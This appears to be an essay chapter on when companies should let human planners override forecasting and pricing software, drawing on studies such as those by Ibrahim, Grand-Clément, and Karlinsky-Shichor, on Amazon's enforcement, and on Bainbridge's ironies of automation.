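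Companies rarely know how often their planners are right, so they have to estimate it from groups of past overrides, as Zalando did when it ranked price changes by predicted margin. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) offers a test of whether an expert is using information that the algorithm lacks. The test takes cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart and checks whether the expert's judgment still predicts the outcome. Suppose software forecasts sales of ten units for each of 200 parts, and a merchant raises the forecast for 50 of them. If those 50 sell 16 units on average and the others sell nine, the merchant noticed something that was not in the data. If both groups sell about ten, the merchant added nothing. The test can also show which cases benefit from the expert's judgment. In an X-ray classification task, human judgment could improve the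 algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of patients, a group that Alur and colleagues could identify in advance.

Another way to filter overrides is to require a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied hotline staff who use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The study does not show how many good overrides the approval requirement discouraged.

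### Why a supervisor may never learn which is better

Any such estimate depends on seeing how decisions turned out, and Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan showed in 2023 that even a perfectly rational supervisor may not see enough outcomes. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) summarizes the model. A decision maker repeatedly sees a machine's recommendation and chooses whether to act, for example by taking a biopsy, but learns whether there was a problem only after acting.

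Suppose an inspector is responsible for 1,000 pumps, 100 of which are cracked. The inspector opens 60 pumps, all of them cracked, and leaves the rest closed. The software flags 90 of the cracked pumps, including 54 of the 60 that the inspector opened, and 44 sound ones. The inspector's records contain six cracks that the software missed. They contain none that only the software flagged, because those 36 pumps are still closed. An inspector who relies on these records will keep overruling the software, even though it flagged 90 cracked pumps and the inspector found 60.

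De Véricourt and Gurkan found that even a rational inspector who allows for the one-sided evidence can fail to learn how good the machine is, and may never stop overruling it some of the time. In some cases, the inspector's confidence in the machine rises and falls indefinitely.

The company can resolve the deadlock by collecting the missing cases. In the example, the software flagged 80 pumps that the inspector did not. If the inspector opens 20 of these at random, about nine will be cracked, and the software's advantage will be clear. Without that sample, more experience of the same kind will only add more one-sided records.

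### Giving the software a fixed weight

Planners who know something useful may still use it badly. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) describes "naïve advice weighting", in which people take a fixed weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

Suppose a planner always enters the average of the algorithm's forecast and their own. For one product, the algorithm forecasts 100 units. The planner has no special information but guesses 140, and enters 120. If customers buy 100, the planner has added an error of 20 units. For another product, the algorithm again forecasts 100, but the planner knows that a competitor has closed and correctly expects 160. Entering 130 corrects only half of the algorithm's error. The planner's forecast should have had no weight in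 the first case and full weight in the second.

In an online experiment, participants who forecast demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's forecasts showed this habit, which increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which data the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and errors fell by 25%. In a third, they taught people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced errors by 34%. Knowing which data a forecast uses is useful in practice because a planner who cannot tell whether it already includes the Easter promotion may count the promotion twice or leave it out.

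*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies a related mistake, correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they partly rest on the same facts. If a planner and an algorithm have both raised their forecasts because of last week's sales, the planner may take the agreement as confirmation and raise the forecast further. In the paper's model, the value of the advice depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows and on how well the person combines the two.

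### Asking only for what the software lacks

If people combine information badly, the company can leave that step to the software. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares two questions a company might ask. The usual one is "What will sales be?" The paper's alternative, the private information adjustment, asks how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for what only the person knows. In both cases, the software determines how the answer is used.

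A planner's full forecast contains errors that an estimate of the news alone does not. Suppose news that only the planner has typically moves demand by 20 units in either direction. To make a full forecast, the planner must also judge the season, the price and past sales, and is typically wrong about these by 30 units. Judging the news adds an error of 10. Subtracting the software's forecast from the planner's still leaves the effect of the news mixed with errors of about 32 units (√(30² + 10²)).

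The best weight on the difference is 20² / (20² + 32²), or about 29%, which reduces the software's typical error from 20 units to about 17. If the planner reports only the adjustment, their answer includes the error of 10 but not the error of 30. The software can then use 80% of the adjustment, and its typical error falls to about 9.

Ibrahim and colleagues proved that, when people make random errors, asking them how much to adjust the software's forecast gives better predictions than asking them for their own forecast. The two questions work equally well for a perfectly consistent forecaster. The advantage of asking for the adjustment grows with the errors people make in using data the software already has, and shrinks with the errors they make in judging their private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these conclusions.

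The method suits planners who have real information the model lacks but are poor forecasters in general, as many of the demand planners in the field studies were. It assumes that planners can separate what only they know from what the software already knows. An answer such as "add 30" also gives the size of the effect but not its cause, so nobody can learn from it what the model is missing.

### Advice that allows for partial adherence

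A company may have to accept that people will follow its software's recommendations only some of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that, in this case, the plan that would work best if people always followed it is not always the best one to recommend.

In their example, which they suggest could describe a new medical treatment, a doctor chooses between a familiar treatment and a new one. The familiar one scores nothing for two periods, then 1 point in every later period. The new one scores 0.1 in the second period and then the same 1 point per period, if the doctor also takes the recommended second step. The doctor's old habits lead to a different second step, which scores −1 in every later period. Each period counts half as much as the one before, so the familiar treatment is worth 0.5 and the new one, done properly, 0.55.

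Now suppose the doctor follows each recommendation half the time. Half of the patients start the new treatment, and each gains 0.05. But with half of those patients the doctor then returns to habit, which lowers the outcome by a full point. The average is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.275, little more than half of what the doctor achieved without the software. The new treatment is worth recommending only if the doctor follows the advice more than 95% of the time.

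Grand-Clément and Pauphilet therefore have the optimizer assume that, at each step, the person will take the recommended action with a certain probability and otherwise act as before. If that assumption is right, its advice is never worse on average than leaving the person alone, and it can be computed about as easily as an ordinary plan.

They also simulated a machine that wears out in eight stages. With full adherence, the best plan is to repair it from the fifth stage on. If the operator's own habit is never to repair anything, that plan is still the best advice as long as the operator follows it at least 88% of the time. At lower adherence, it can earn up to 13% less than advice designed for such an operator. The loss is at most about 4% if the operator would repair a broken machine unprompted. Adherence well below 88% is common. For example, merchants in the experiment on removing car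 parts overrode the tool 71% of the time.

The method treats an override as a return to old habits. If the optimizer's model is correct, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume for most of their results, an override cannot improve on the best plan. That assumption rules out cases where a scheduler knows about a worn pump that the model leaves out. The method is therefore a good way to limit the damage from habit, but a company that uses it still needs another way to find out what its planners know.

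### Letting people change a little

People may follow a model more often if they have some control over its output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested this in three studies. In the first, participants forecast how high school students had ranked on a standardized math test, and earned more for accurate forecasts. They chose between using their own forecasts and those of a statistical model that they knew was imperfect.

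Only about a third of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About three quarters chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, and a similar share did when they could change only some of the forecasts. Participants' own forecasts were worse than the model's, so those who could make changes did better overall, since more of them used the model. In the second study, people liked the model nearly as much when they could move its forecasts by only 2 points as when they could move them by 10.

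A company could use this result with little risk. A 2-point change can worsen a forecast by at most 2 points, which is a small loss if the person would otherwise ignore a much better model. But the participants, like those in the earlier experiments, had no information that the model lacked. A planner who knows that a customer has just canceled half of an order needs to change the forecast by far more than 2%. A tight limit would block that change, even while keeping the planner content with the system. The company would need a separate process for large changes, perhaps one that requires a written reason.

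### Replacing salespeople with models of themselves

Some companies have better records of what their people decided than of what the best decision would have been. They can build a model of how those people decide and use it in their place. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer tried this in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* at the aluminum seller described earlier, where salespeople set a price for each request because the company has thousands of products and no price list.

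The researchers ran a regression for each of 17 salespeople to predict the profit margin that person would choose, using the weight of the order, the cost of the metal, market prices, the need for cutting and the customer's buying history. Each model learned only what the salesperson usually did, not which prices customers had accepted. Unlike the salespeople, the models applied these pricing rules consistently. The salespeople cut their margins after a good day, for example, and priced lower before reaching their monthly bonus target than after it.

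During the experiment's eight working days, a salesperson first entered a price for each quote. For a random 58% of the 2,075 quotes, an email then showed the price the salesperson's own model would have set. For the rest, a similar email asked the salesperson to confirm the price but gave no recommendation. Profit per product line averaged $105 with the recommendation and $94 without it, a gain of 11%. The gain came from customers accepting more quotes, not from higher profit on each sale.

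Chance probably explains part of the 11% gain. Salespeople moved their prices toward the model's on 19% of lines when they saw its price and on 14% when they did not, so the recommendation seems to have prompted an extra change on only about one line in twenty. To produce the whole gain, each of those changes would have had to add about $200, roughly the full profit on an accepted line. Where salespeople kept their original price, customers accepted 52% of lines when the salesperson had seen the model's price and 45% when they had not. The recommendation cannot have caused that difference, because it did not change the prices those customers were offered.

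The researchers also simulated six months of quotes, using a model of how customers respond to prices. The salespeople's own prices would have earned about $2.42 million, and letting the software price every quote would have earned 4.9% more. They then trained a second program to predict whether the salesperson or the software would earn more on each quote. It assigned 68% of the quotes to the software and the rest to the salespeople, which would have earned 7.8% more than the salespeople alone.

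Salespeople did better than the model on very small and very large orders, on unusually cheap or expensive metal, and on quotes with many different items. Columbia Business School, where Netzer works, also lists orders from new customers. These are mostly cases where the regression has few similar examples to learn from. The chief executive had rated the salespeople by expertise. The models improved on the less expert ones by about $15 a quote and on the experts by only $5. Returning the right quotes to the salespeople then added $9 a quote for the experts and $3 for the others.

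Under a simpler rule, the company would use the model's price unless the salesperson's was far from it, on the assumption that a small difference was noise and a large one meant the salesperson knew something. This earned 6.7% more than the salespeople alone, which agrees with the finding by Fildes and colleagues that planners' large changes are sounder than their small ones.

The two rules suit different kinds of knowledge. The first saves labor because salespeople never see the routine quotes. But a customer who places an ordinary order and mentions on the phone that a machine is idle without it will get the standard price. The second rule catches that case, but salespeople have to price every order first. Both estimates depend on the simulated customers, whose urgency the researchers could infer only from how unusual the salesperson's price was.

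Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied the same division of labor in an experiment on fact-checking. The best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's prediction. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the cases, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how accurate their own information was.

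A company can also keep using a model of a salesperson after that person leaves. One salesperson told the researchers that colleagues could use the tool to price quotes for absent coworkers, which they had avoided because it took too long. The model reflects the person's pricing rule as last estimated, but it doesn't include news that arrives by phone.

### Enforcement at Amazon

Amazon's retail division forbade most overrides. Its program Hands off the Wheel, which Spencer Soper of Bloomberg described in 2018, moved demand forecasting, ordering and some negotiations with suppliers from employees to software. Many of those employees took other jobs at the company. If Amazon's buyers were like the car parts merchants, the ban probably cost more on new products than on established ones. The public accounts do not compare products with and without overrides, so they do not show the ban's effect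 on new or established products.

A staffing pilot at Amazon's warehouses met more resistance. The software rechecks staffing about every three minutes and recommends moving workers to busier areas. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), citing documents seen by Business Insider, puts the projected savings at nearly 7 million hours and $193 million a year. Managers kept overriding the software and asked engineers to switch it off, arguing that it overreacted to brief slowdowns and pulled people away from urgent work, according to Fadilpasic (2026), in *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, and Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). But internal documents also describe overstaffing and altered time records that hid working hours, so some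 overrides may have served the managers more than the warehouse. Planners at Amazon made "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026, and according to one document, nobody could measure the algorithm's accuracy without it. Amazon called the premise of the reporting incorrect, according to the Chinese news summary IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026). It said that it was testing the tool at a small number of American warehouses, that managers still made the final decisions, and that the quoted views came from an early planning document. It also disputed the projected savings, calling them hypothetical. A company does need some cases in which people follow the software to measure its accuracy, but it could get them by enforcing the recommendations on a random sample of shifts.

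### When people handle only the exceptions

Each of these filters leaves people with fewer and harder cases. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the process and take over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who only watches may become an inexperienced one. Taking over is also harder than routine control because the process is already behaving strangely. The operator needs a current understanding of the process, which people build by controlling it and cannot gain in a few seconds.

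Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it manually, but their successors will lack them. A company that introduces an optimizer may see its planners make good overrides for years and conclude that the arrangement works. The most successful automated systems may require the most operator training, because operators rarely have to step in.

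Later evidence supports part of this. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Their hand-flying held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practiced it. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, choosing the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments. Planners and dispatchers depend on skills like these last three.

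Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In 1,443 examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterward. The decline suggests that skill can fade within months, but the study was not a randomized trial, so different patients or heavier workloads may explain some of the difference.

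Accepting overrides becomes less worthwhile as a planner's skill fades. Suppose the day-shift scheduler at the workshop stops running the machines and then notices the bad pump on 4 of the 10 bad days instead of 9, but still makes 9 unnecessary requests. The chance that a request is right drops from 50% to 31%, barely above the break-even point, and the average gain from accepting one drops from €60 to €6. A manager who relies on the scheduler's record from last year will not notice the change.

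Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The cost of regular practice can be roughly estimated from the aluminum seller's figures. In the simulation, dividing the quotes between salespeople and models earned about $189,000 more over six months than the salespeople alone. If the company gave a random tenth of the models' quotes back to the salespeople, it would lose about a tenth of that gain, or $19,000. The salespeople would stay in practice on ordinary orders, and the company could keep comparing their prices with the models'.
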